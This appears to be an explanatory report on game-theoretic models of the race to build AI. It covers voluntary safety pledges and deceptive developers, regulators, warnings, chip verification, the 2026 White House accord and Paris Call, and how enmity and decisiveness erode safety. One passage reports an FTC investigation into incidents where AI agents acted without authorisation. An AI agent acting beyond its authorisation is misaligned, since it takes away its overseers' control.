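Han and colleagues let their five strategies spread by imitation among 100 developers. In the first version, a developer that kept its pledge punishes a rival that cheated. Punishment always reduces the cheat's speed by 1. Efficient punishment slows the punisher by only 0.3, while inefficient punishment slows it by 1, which brings it to a complete stop. At a disaster probability of 60 per cent, the paper's payoff formulas give the following results for a race between a cheat and a developer that kept its pledge.

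| | Honest developer's speed | Cheat's speed | Honest developer's payoff | Cheat's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 61.0 |
| Efficient punishment | 0.7 | 0.5 | 71.5 | 1.7 |
| Inefficient punishment | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 21.8 |

The punisher wins the race if punishment is efficient, and it earns more than it would against an honest rival. If punishment is inefficient, the deceptive developer is slow but is the only one to finish, so it still wins the prize.

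In the innovation zone, where developers earn most if all are unsafe, openly unsafe developers become the most common. This happens even when punishment is efficient, although punishment would suppress unsafe development there if there were no pledges. Openly unsafe developers have made no pledge to break, so punishers don't punish them and instead race unsafely against them. Han and colleagues consider this the main advantage of voluntary pledges over a penalty on all unsafe work, which would reduce risk-taking even where risk-taking raises developers' average payoff.

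In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that pledge, keep their pledge and punish cheats prevail. Apart from the cost of pledging, they do no worse than an openly unsafe rival when they meet one, and they do much better when they meet each other. If punishment is inefficient, adding pledges to it lowers the overall frequency of unsafe development in this zone. More efficient punishment lowers it further.

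Some cheats survive, however, when punishment is inefficient, and the payoffs suggest why. A cheat gets 21.8 against a punisher, less than the 51 it would get by keeping its pledge, so cheats do not easily spread among punishers. But as long as nobody cheats, honest developers that don't punish earn as much as those that do, so they can become common by chance, and a cheat gets 61 against one of them. Once cheats are common, they earn 30.8 against each other, while a punisher that meets one has a negative payoff. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation might be a more effective punishment.

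Han and colleagues find that AS-out becomes the most common strategy at higher probabilities of disaster, in the rest of the dilemma zone and in the compliance zone. Almost all developers then act safely without any agreement. The high level of safety makes sense, but the payoffs don't easily explain why AS-out does better than the honest pledgers. A pledger has no agreement with an AS-out developer, so under the model's rules it races unsafely and takes the prize. At a disaster probability of 90 per cent, the pledger gets about 15 and the AS-out developer 0.6, while each earns about 51 against its own kind. Risk dominance should therefore favour the pledgers. In a variant where pledgers stay safe even without an agreement, Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety but a somewhat different mix of strategies.

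The results are much the same when an outside institution, rather than rival developers, punishes cheats. Honest developers then keep their full speed, and none can leave punishment to others. If the institution reduces a cheat's speed by only 0.5, pledges do less to promote safety in the dilemma zone. The model assumes that both rivals and the institution always detect a broken agreement. The results therefore show how much punishment must slow the cheat and how little it must slow the punisher, but not how well pledges work when deception can stay hidden.

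### Pledges among several developers

Han and colleagues leave the study of pledges among more than two developers to later work. In a race for a single prize, the simplest such pledge takes effect only if every developer signs, because one openly unsafe developer would be enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize.

Suppose five developers sign, each of a developer's four rivals is independently 90 per cent likely to keep its pledge, and the disaster probability is 60 per cent. Counting only the prize, an honest developer gets 20 per round if all four rivals keep their pledges and nothing otherwise. The chance that all four do is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, so its expected payoff is 13.1. Refusing to sign would start an openly unsafe race worth 12 to each developer, so honesty is hardly better than having no agreement, even though each rival is very likely to be honest. Deception yields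 about 49 if nobody detects it.

The next table shows how the requirements rise with the number of developers at the same disaster probability. The third column applies when all the other developers are honest and a developer caught cheating gets nothing.

| Developers | Honest payoff if all are honest | Detection needed to deter a lone cheat | Confidence needed in each rival to prefer honesty to refusing |
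|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 17% | 60% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 44% | 77% |
| 4 | 25 | 58% | 84% |
| 5 | 20 | 67% | 88% |

The required chance of detection rises with the number of developers because the temptation to be the only unsafe one grows, as it did without pledges. Detection must be more likely than 1 − 1/(Nps), where N is the number of developers and s is the speed advantage. Monitoring that would sustain an agreement between two developers could therefore fail among five.

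Existing models of pledges in larger groups cover other games. *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, includes false pledgers in groups of five. A player proposes an agreement, pays to arrange it and takes part only if enough members commit. Anyone who commits and then contributes nothing pays compensation.

Cheating is easy to deter in that game. Suppose a contribution costs 1, the pot grows fourfold and arranging the agreement costs 0.25. A cheat keeps the 1 but loses the 0.8 its contribution would have returned, so it gains only 0.2. Honest pledging is risk-dominant over false pledging once the compensation reaches about 0.15, according to the formula Han and colleagues derive. These low figures do not carry over to the AI race, where a cheat among five honest developers triples its expected payoff.

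The number of members that must sign is more relevant to the race. When the pot grows fourfold, an agreement can succeed against players who refuse to commit if at least three of the five members sign, but all five must sign if the pot only doubles. Flores and Han also find that a high threshold works best when fines are heavy, because agreements that need many members attract cheats, who can then be fined. When fines are light, contributions survive most easily at an intermediate threshold.

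Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, model a situation closer to the technology industry, in which firms agree on which of them will adopt a more profitable technology. They leave firms that make false pledges out of the version with many firms because, they argue, a firm gains little by breaking such an agreement. A firm in an AI race could gain a great deal by breaking one.

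If an agreement needs every signature, any developer can also block it by refusing to sign. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) examines how an institution should divide a fixed budget between getting players to join an agreement and getting them to keep it, and argues that joining deserves as much attention as compliance. In the race of five, a developer that thinks each rival is only 80 per cent likely to keep its pledge expects 8.2 from signing honestly and 12 from refusing. A payment of about 4 for signing would make up the difference. A deceptive developer would collect the same payment, so the payment would have to depend on evidence that the developer had kept its pledge.

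## Detection, disclosure and verification

Paying developers that keep their pledges, or fining those that break them, requires a way to tell the two apart. Han and colleagues model detection with a single probability, p_fo, that an unsafe developer is found out in each round. A developer that is found out earns nothing from that round's sales, and a safe rival takes the whole market for the round. But the exposed developer keeps its position in the race and can still win the prize.

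### What exposure costs

Exposure of this kind does little to deter unsafe development when the prize is large and near. At a disaster probability of 60 per cent, an unsafe developer with a safe rival expects 61 per round if it is never exposed. If exposure is certain in every round, it still expects 60, because it loses only its income from sales. Safe development yields 51 in both cases. Certain exposure lowers the disaster probability at which a safe race becomes an equilibrium by only half a percentage point, from 66.5 to 66 per cent.

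When the prize is a million steps away, developers compete almost entirely for sales, and the same penalty becomes strong. The next table gives the disaster probabilities above which developers earn more in a safe race, and those above which safe development risk-dominates unsafe development.

| Chance of exposure per round | Developers earn more in a safe race | Safety is risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
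| 0 | above 50% | above 64% |
| 10% | above 49% | above 56% |
| 25% | above 47% | above 40% |
| 50% | above 33% | always |

When unsafe development has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, imitation still favours it in some races where developers would earn more if all were safe. At 25 per cent, imitation favours safety in some races where developers would earn more if all were unsafe, which is too much monitoring by Han and colleagues' measure of welfare.

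The risk of exposure also changes the value of conditional safety, because a developer that copies an unsafe rival may be exposed itself, while one that stays safe wins the market if the rival is exposed. With these values, staying safe against an unsafe rival has the higher payoff once the chance of exposure passes about 43 per cent.

The penalty can matter more than the chance of exposure. If the first exposure disqualified a developer from the near prize, a chance of exposure of about 0.3 per cent per round would deter it from cheating a safe rival when the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. Over the 67 rounds of the race, this adds up to a chance of roughly one in six, which is also the break-even chance for detection at the start.

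### Regulators that companies can size up

Han and colleagues fix the chance of exposure in advance, whereas Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) let it depend on the regulators in *Both Eyes Open*. They study regulatory markets, a proposal in which a government licenses private regulators and requires every AI company to submit to one of them. A capable regulator pays for expert staff and good tests and catches an unsafe company with probability h, while a lax one saves the money and catches nobody. A company that is caught must slow down to a fraction of the safe speed.

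Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before they choose whether to develop safely. Some companies always develop safely, some never do, and others do so only if the regulator is capable.

Suppose a regulator catches an unsafe company with probability h and completely stops any company it catches. Suppose also that the disaster probability is 60 per cent and only the near prize counts. A safe company gets 50 against a safe rival and 100h against an unsafe one, since it wins if the regulator catches the rival. An unsafe company gets 60(1 − h) against a safe rival and 30(1 − h²) against an unsafe one. Safety becomes risk-dominant when h exceeds about 24 per cent, or a third if the disaster probability is 50 per cent.

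Getting regulators to be capable is harder. Bova and colleagues compare a *bounty*, which pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company, with a *vigilant incentive*, which pays unless the regulator missed unsafe work it should have caught. In the following example, the payment is 2, capable inspection costs 1, and all companies are safe only under a capable regulator.

| Government pays | Profit of a capable regulator | Profit of a lax regulator |
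|---|---|---|
| Every regulator | 1 | 2 |
| A bounty | −1 | 0 |
| A vigilant incentive | 1 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a capable regulator deters the companies it inspects from cutting safety, so it has nobody to catch and loses money. Regulators therefore become lax, and companies cut safety again. The vigilant incentive rewards regulators for deterring companies as well as for catching them.

A lax regulator's payoff of zero under the vigilant incentive assumes that the government discovers every miss. If the government discovers only some misses, a lax regulator keeps part of the payment. With these numbers, a lax regulator does better than a capable one unless the government discovers more than half of the misses. Bova and colleagues therefore stress that the government must keep a strong monitoring capacity of its own.

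Regulators' incentive to invest in inspection also depends on some companies being willing to cut safety. If every company were safe whatever its regulator did, a lax regulator would have no violations to miss and would earn 2, while a capable one would earn 1. Regulators would then have reason to stop investing in inspection, and they would not notice if a company later cut safety.

### Warnings that rivals do not believe

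Inspection can reveal whether a developer works safely, but the developer may also have private evidence of how dangerous its systems are. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes two laboratories, each with a private warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

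A laboratory has a motive to exaggerate its warnings, since an unsafe developer gains as much from frightening its rival into developing safely as from winning the rival's trust with a false pledge. The rival can work this out too, and may dismiss a true warning.

A laboratory can exaggerate a danger without forging results, by publishing only the tests that raised an alarm. Suppose a rival thinks the systems are 20 per cent likely to be dangerous, and a test raises an alarm for 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If the laboratory announces a single test in advance and reports the result whatever it is, an alarm raises the rival's estimate to 69 per cent. If it runs ten independent tests and publishes only one that raised an alarm, the estimate should rise only to 28 per cent, because ten tests of a harmless system produce at least one alarm 65 per cent of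 the time. A rival that doesn't know how many tests were run has to allow for selective reporting, so the practice also weakens warnings from laboratories that report everything.

The paper likewise finds that a warning is most credible to a rival that is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. This is a problem in a race, because a rival with similar systems is also the one a laboratory most needs to avoid falling behind, and showing it the evidence may reveal how the laboratory's own systems work.

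Developers may not change their behaviour even when they all believe a warning. The paper calls this a *hysteresis trap*, in which each laboratory sets too high a threshold of risk for acting because it fears losing its place in the race. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. The trap can arise in the earlier example, where first place is worth 100 and second place 20. When the probability of disaster is between 40 and 67 per cent, each developer does best to copy its rival. Two developers that have been safe can therefore stay safe when the risk falls to 45 per cent, but if both have been unsafe, neither has a reason to stop first even when evidence shows that the risk has risen to 60 per cent.

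The laboratories then need assurance about each other's response, and further evidence of danger provides it only if the risk rises above 67 per cent. They could deal with both the disbelief and the trap by promising beforehand to start the safety project together if a test that both can run gives a specified result.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

Developers may also not know how far their rivals have got. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) studies a race in which two developers trade performance against safety, and a disaster harms both. It compares three cases: capabilities are unknown, each developer knows only its own capability, or each knows its own and its rival's.

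Developers compete less when public knowledge reveals a large gap between them, because the outcome no longer depends much on safety work, but they have more reason to cut corners when it reveals that they are close.

The balance depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. A common formula for that chance is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

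where m measures decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10 and almost 100 per cent if m is 100. Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. The opposite view, that openness about capabilities raises the risk, comes from the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the smallest lead wins for certain.

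In a less decisive race, cutting corners brings a smaller gain. Developers that know both their own and their rival's capability respond by doing more safety work, except when they are nearly level. Those that know only their own capability are still willing to take risks, since they may be closer to their rival than they think. Emery and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, attributing its preference for speed over safety partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress towards a bomb.

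They also find that the danger grows if the loser's systems can cause a disaster too. Losers tend to be the less capable developers, which cut more corners on safety, and each developer can leave some of the safety work to the other.

Inspecting safety work may do harm if it also shows two closely matched developers how close they are. In a decisive race, where capability largely determines the winner, inspectors would do better to report only whether each developer has kept its safety pledge. If luck plays a larger part, also publishing the developers' capabilities could make the race safer.

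### Verification and the head start

Verification can work by making detection more likely or by making it earlier. The size of the violation affects both. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove what the chip has been used for. Inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices for tampering. If n of them are compromised and inspectors test a fraction f, the chance of catching at least one is

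1 − (1 − f)^n

At a sampling rate of one in a thousand, the chance of discovery is 63 per cent if 1,000 devices are compromised. The same formula gives about 10 per cent for 100 devices and 95 per cent for 3,000.

Sampling is better at catching large projects than small ones. Training a forbidden model takes many chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model out of the system may require only one compromised device, which the sample would miss 999 times in 1,000. They therefore want several independent checks, including factory monitoring, a register of chips and data centres, and searches by national intelligence agencies. They also assume that states can retaliate once they detect a violation.

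Early detection limits how long a cheat can stay ahead. In the earlier example from the RAND report, a country that accelerated alone gained 32 if its rival never responded. The next table shows how much smaller that gain is when the rival does respond, again with a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round.

| Rounds before the rival responds | Gain from accelerating first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 8.7 |
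| 6 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 23.0 |

The shared cost deters cheating only if it exceeds the gain from cheating. Verification can reduce that gain just by shortening the delay before cheating is detected, even if no institution punishes anyone. It can't reduce the gain below the value of the shortest possible head start.

The delay that an agreement can tolerate may shrink over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a pause in which both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months. Neither develops more capable systems, so the gap between them stays the same, but a secret project would advance faster the later it began. After 24 months, the follower could catch up with the leader in 5.7 months, compared with 12 at the start of the pause.

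A shorter response window requires more monitoring. Gan assumes that countries will pay for monitoring only as long as it costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In the main example, that condition fails when the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both countries also carry out matched safety research that each can verify, cooperation can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start.

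These times are short compared with the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case. The problem is worse when rivals have similar resources. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan's figures come from a scenario with assumed national payoffs, so the exact number of months is not reliable. The mechanism is more reliable, and it suggests that limiting the growth of computing power during the pause would keep the window open for longer. Gan also cites a problem that the model omits. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Secure chips might help if they could prove compliance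 without giving inspectors access to the AI models.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

Two recent pledges can be compared with these requirements. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the first, the White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the other three measures.

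Outsiders can easily see whether a company has an auditor and a committee, but it is harder for them to see whether its controls work, because the auditors report to the company's own board. A deceptive developer could therefore meet the visible terms of the accord while secretly cutting safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that the accord leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it specifies no single testing method. In the model of Bova and colleagues, a company has to accept whatever regulator it meets, but an unsafe company that can choose has an incentive to pick a lax one.

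President Trump told reporters that the companies in a voluntary accord on AI standards are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord's four commitments don't give any of them a right to inspect another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

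Some punishment could still come from outside the accord. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, reports that on 30 September the US Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed and contained incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had themselves disclosed some such incidents. If a company expects to be investigated only if it discloses an incident, it has less reason to disclose the next one, so a penalty for concealment would have to be heavier than the consequences of reporting.

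The second pledge is the Paris Call of 9 November, which the French presidency published (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Its signatories accept that no single actor "can solely manage all these risks" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They include six countries and ten companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

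The Paris Call would make more of the evidence public. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promise to report their systems' known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and establish ways to shut them down. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a common format and a shared repository. They also plan stronger alerts about serious incidents, and governments intend to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. A common format makes it harder to publish only convenient results, provided developers must also report which tests they ran. Whistleblowers matter because employees are the most likely to know when a public safety claim is false.

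A breach still carries no set penalty. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the declaration as non-binding and quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor who supports its content but says it will never work without regulators to follow up. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar complaint from the French group CeSIA. Policymakers did promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage. Liability would make a developer bear more of the harm that its disasters cause to others, but a deceptive developer would pay nothing unless a disaster occurred.

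| Requirement in the models | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can observe a breach | Mostly not, since auditors report to the company's board | Partly, through published results, alerts and whistleblowers |
| A breach brings a penalty | None in the text | None in the text |
| The pledge lapses if a rival refuses or cheats | No | No |
| A limit on speed or a pause | No | No |

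Better observation changes little in a race for a near prize unless there is a penalty or a planned response by rivals. A deceptive developer may lose some sales, but losses of this kind did not deter unsafe development in Han and colleagues' model. Observation would have more effect if customers, courts or governments responded by delaying the developer's next system.

A separate group of 20 countries has asked for something closer to what the models require. In a statement at the United Nations in September, they urged member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

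## When safety is a matter of degree

A developer can also do only part of its safety work, for example by testing a system for two weeks instead of two months. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each developer has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety is s, the AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

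A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, the developer doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### How safe the leader can afford to be

Suppose the developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next one by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower prefers to overtake if

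s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest at which the follower has no reason to overtake the leader. If the lead is at least e, the leader can be completely safe.

For example, let the leader's capability be 0.8 and the follower's 0.5, with an enmity of 0.4. The leader's safety is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the probability of disaster is 25 per cent. The follower could win with a safety of 0.45, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.45, but it gets the same payoff by letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45). If the leader raised its safety to 0.85, the follower could win with a safety of 0.55 and expect a payoff of 0.55, which is better than the 0.51 it would get by losing.

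If enmity is 1 and the capabilities are unchanged, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises to 70 per cent. The follower gets nothing if the leader wins, so the leader has to cut its own safety this far to keep the follower from overtaking it.

Enmity depends partly on how much of the prize the winner keeps. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose that in the last example each developer pledges half, and values donated money, its own or its rival's, 60 per cent as much as money it keeps. Success is then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser. The smaller gap has the same effect as reducing enmity from 1 to 0.625, so the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.48. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.38 even though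 it gives away half its profits, and the follower's rises from 0 to 0.14. A pledge of 80 per cent would make the leader completely safe. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should bind only if every developer signs, and concede that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

### Stepping aside

Staying in the race seems odd for a follower when safety is very low. In a forum exchange, one participant imagined a developer that has let its risk of disaster rise to 99 per cent, with a rival slightly ahead at 98 per cent. If the developer commits to dropping out, the rival can finish at a risk of about 1 per cent. With the payoffs above, dropping out is worth 0.99 × (1 − e) and winning is worth 0.01, so dropping out is better unless enmity (e) is above about 0.99.

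These levels of risk are an equilibrium if enmity is 0.5, because a lead of 0.01 then gives the leader a safety of 0.02. The follower never wins in that equilibrium, so leaving the race would not change its payoff unless the leader saw it go, believed it would stay out and raised its own safety in response. That can't happen in the model, because everyone chooses only once.

The other participant replied that if developers can respond, the race resembles a game of chicken, in which each wants the other to give way first. When two equal developers race at an enmity of 0.5, one that gives way gets about 0.5 and the one that stays gets about 1. If neither gives way, both get almost nothing. A clear lead makes the problem easier, since the follower is unlikely to win anyway.

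### More developers and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is high, differences in capability usually decide the race, and cutting safety adds little to a developer's chance of winning. They compare three cases, in which developers know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

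| Enmity | µ | Developers | Know no capabilities | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Developers that know no capabilities, not even their own, all choose the same safety. A small cut ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also makes the developer's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain εes/µ equals the cost ε/n when

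s = µ/(en)

and safety is complete if µ is at least en. Adding developers lowers safety because each is less likely to be the one whose AI matters.

When developers know everyone's capabilities, a race with more developers is more dangerous because the top two are closer in capability, with an average gap of µ/(n + 1).

A developer that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Only weak developers take risks, so the winner can be dangerous only if every developer is weak. When µ is high, adding developers makes this less likely, so the risk falls from 3 to 1 per cent in the last two rows.

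Ignorance of all capabilities is never the most dangerous case, but which of the other two is more dangerous depends on enmity and µ. When capabilities are public, the leader can see exactly how much safety it needs to give up, which is little if it is far ahead and more if it is not.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging projects, building trust between rivals and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks saves little time. They recommend splitting projects only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams would not know each other's capabilities.

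### When a tiny cut decides the race

If two developers know they are equally capable, neither has a lead, and both give up all safety whenever enmity is above zero. This happens even at an enmity of 0.01, when each values the other's success at 0.99.

The smallest difference in score decides the winner. Suppose both developers have a safety of s and each wins half the time. Each then expects a payoff of (1 − e/2)s. A developer that cuts its safety very slightly is certain to win and expects almost s, a gain of about es/2. It can make the cut so small that the added danger is negligible. Its rival can then do the same, and neither has a reason to stop until no safety is left.

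*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this feature. In its version of the race, whoever invests more in capability wins, so the payoffs have a "cliff" where the developers' investments are equal. The post attributes the loss of safety to this cliff, not to indifference about a rival's success. According to the post, it is unrealistic to assume that the developer that invests more in capability always wins, or that developers can shift their effort by arbitrarily small amounts.

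Dropping only the assumption of tiny shifts does not help much. If the smallest possible cut in safety is δ, a developer no longer gains by undercutting once es/2 is at most δ, where e is enmity and s is safety. Both developers can therefore remain at a safety of 2δ/e. If δ is 0.01, that is 0.02 at an enmity of 1 and 0.2 at an enmity of 0.1, and complete safety is an equilibrium only if enmity is 0.02 or less.

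### A smoother race

The post therefore lets the less capable developer win sometimes. Let f be the first developer's chance of winning, and let s₁ and s₂ be the two developers' levels of safety. With the payoffs used so far, the first developer expects

v = f × s₁ + (1 − f) × (1 − e) × s₂

Moving resources from safety to capability raises f and lowers s₁. Each increase in f replaces a rival's win, worth (1 − e)s₂, with a win of its own, worth s₁. The fall in s₁ costs something only if the developer wins. After dividing the gain and the cost by f × s₁, the move pays if

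(relative fall in s₁) / (relative rise in f) < 1 − (1 − e)s₂/s₁

The right side is the share of its expected value that the developer loses if its rival wins instead. This share equals e when the developer and its rival are equally safe. If the left side is larger, the developer gains by moving resources back to safety.

Suppose both developers have a safety of 0.8, each wins half the time and enmity is 0.5, so each expects 0.6. One of them can lower its safety to 0.78, a fall of 2.5 per cent. If this raises its chance of winning to 0.52, a rise of 4 per cent, the ratio of the two percentages is 0.63 and its expected payoff drops slightly, to 0.598. If its chance rises to 0.54 instead, the ratio is 0.31 and its expected payoff rises to 0.605.

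The post also argues that a developer facing a much more cautious rival should add safety. This is true only if the rival's win is worth more to the developer than its own win. At an enmity of 0.5 and an own safety of 0.4, a rival's safety of 0.9 makes the rival's win worth 0.45, and the developer should add safety even if it then loses more often. If the rival's safety is 0.6, its win is worth only 0.3, and cutting safety may still raise the developer's expected payoff.

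A reckless rival creates the opposite problem. Suppose a developer cares only that the AI is safe, not who builds it. Its safety is 0.9 and its chance of winning is 10 per cent, against a rival with a safety of 0.1. Copying the rival's methods completely would lower its safety to 0.1 and raise its chance of winning to 50 per cent, and partial copying would change both numbers in proportion. The overall chance of a safe result is 18 per cent with no copying and 10 per cent with complete copying. It peaks at 22.5 per cent, when the developer lowers its safety to 0.6 and has a 25 per cent chance of winning. This partial cut makes a safe result more likely because the reckless rival wins less often. The post first gave a different threshold for this case, but a commenter showed that the developer should cut safety whenever its chance of winning is below one quarter, and the author agreed.

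The same inequality applies to a lone developer working to a deadline. In this case, failing to meet the deadline takes the place of losing to a rival, and the world then goes on as before. If waiting is worth more than succeeding now, perhaps because a later generation would be wiser, the developer should do only safety research.

### Does a smoother race make developers safe?

The inequality shows when a cut pays, but not where two developers that both follow it end up. That depends on how decisive the race is. In the formula used earlier for the value of information about rivals, a developer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)), where this e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures decisiveness. Let the lead be the difference between the two scores, and let the developers be equally capable. At equal safety, a small cut ε then raises the chance of winning by εm/4. This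 is worth es × εm/4, where e is enmity again, and the cut costs ε/2. The two are equal when

s = 2/(me)

or at complete safety if this is above 1.

| Decisiveness m | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Highest score always wins | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The objection is therefore correct about zero safety, which developers choose only when luck plays no part in the race. But a smooth race, in which luck does play a part, can still be very dangerous. At a decisiveness of 10, a developer that accepts ten percentage points more risk than an equally capable rival wins 73 per cent of the time. If enmity is 1, both developers accept an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

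A commenter on the post argues that information was so harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model because uncertainty about capabilities smooths out the cliff and full information brings it back. The commenter expects real races to stay uncertain and to leave something for the loser, so a little more information would probably do no harm. In support of this, Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only in decisive races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, too, moderate uncertainty about who can win makes a pause rational in more cases.

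Another commenter doubts that the final prize drives developers. Each slightly stronger system brings in money and staff immediately, so a developer may gain by cutting safety in every one of hundreds of small rounds. The rewards in such a race come steadily, without a sudden jump, and all of them favour capability. The post's author agreed that this case was important.

### When the most reckless developer sets the danger

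In the races above, only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that the danger depends on the least restricted system, whether or not it wins. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. If any developer exceeds a critical level of looseness, which none of them knows, there is a catastrophe and every developer loses 1. Otherwise one developer wins a prize, and looser restrictions raise a developer's chance of winning it.

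In any equilibrium without randomisation, all developers choose the same restrictions, even if they value the prize differently. A developer stricter than the loosest one can relax its restrictions to match and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. The shared level therefore depends only on the developer that values the prize most, because it is the first to gain from relaxing restrictions further.

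Polborn illustrates these differences with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. Compton wrote that when he first heard an atomic bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. In the model, this corresponds to putting no value on the prize, and such caution cannot restrain a rival with a stronger desire to win.

The result depends on the assumption that only the less restricted systems are dangerous. If every system brought its own risk, a strict developer would add to the danger by relaxing its restrictions, so it might keep them. Polborn also notes that when looser development costs money, developers that value the prize much less than others do may stay stricter.

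The next table shows the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, calculated from Polborn's formula on the assumption that the risk rises in proportion to looseness and that the catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. A developer that is 10 per cent looser than a single rival wins 57 per cent of the time when decisiveness is low and 95 per cent of the time when it is high.

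| Developers | Low decisiveness | High decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Adding developers makes the race safer in Polborn's model but usually more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If developers in Armstrong's model know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', a small cut in safety improves each one's chances just as much in a larger field. But the cut harms a developer only if it wins, which is less likely in a larger field, so the expected harm shrinks. In Polborn's model, a small cut in safety is less likely to change the winner when there are many developers. A developer that cuts safety more than the others also bears the added danger whether it wins or loses, and that expected harm hardly shrinks as the field grows.

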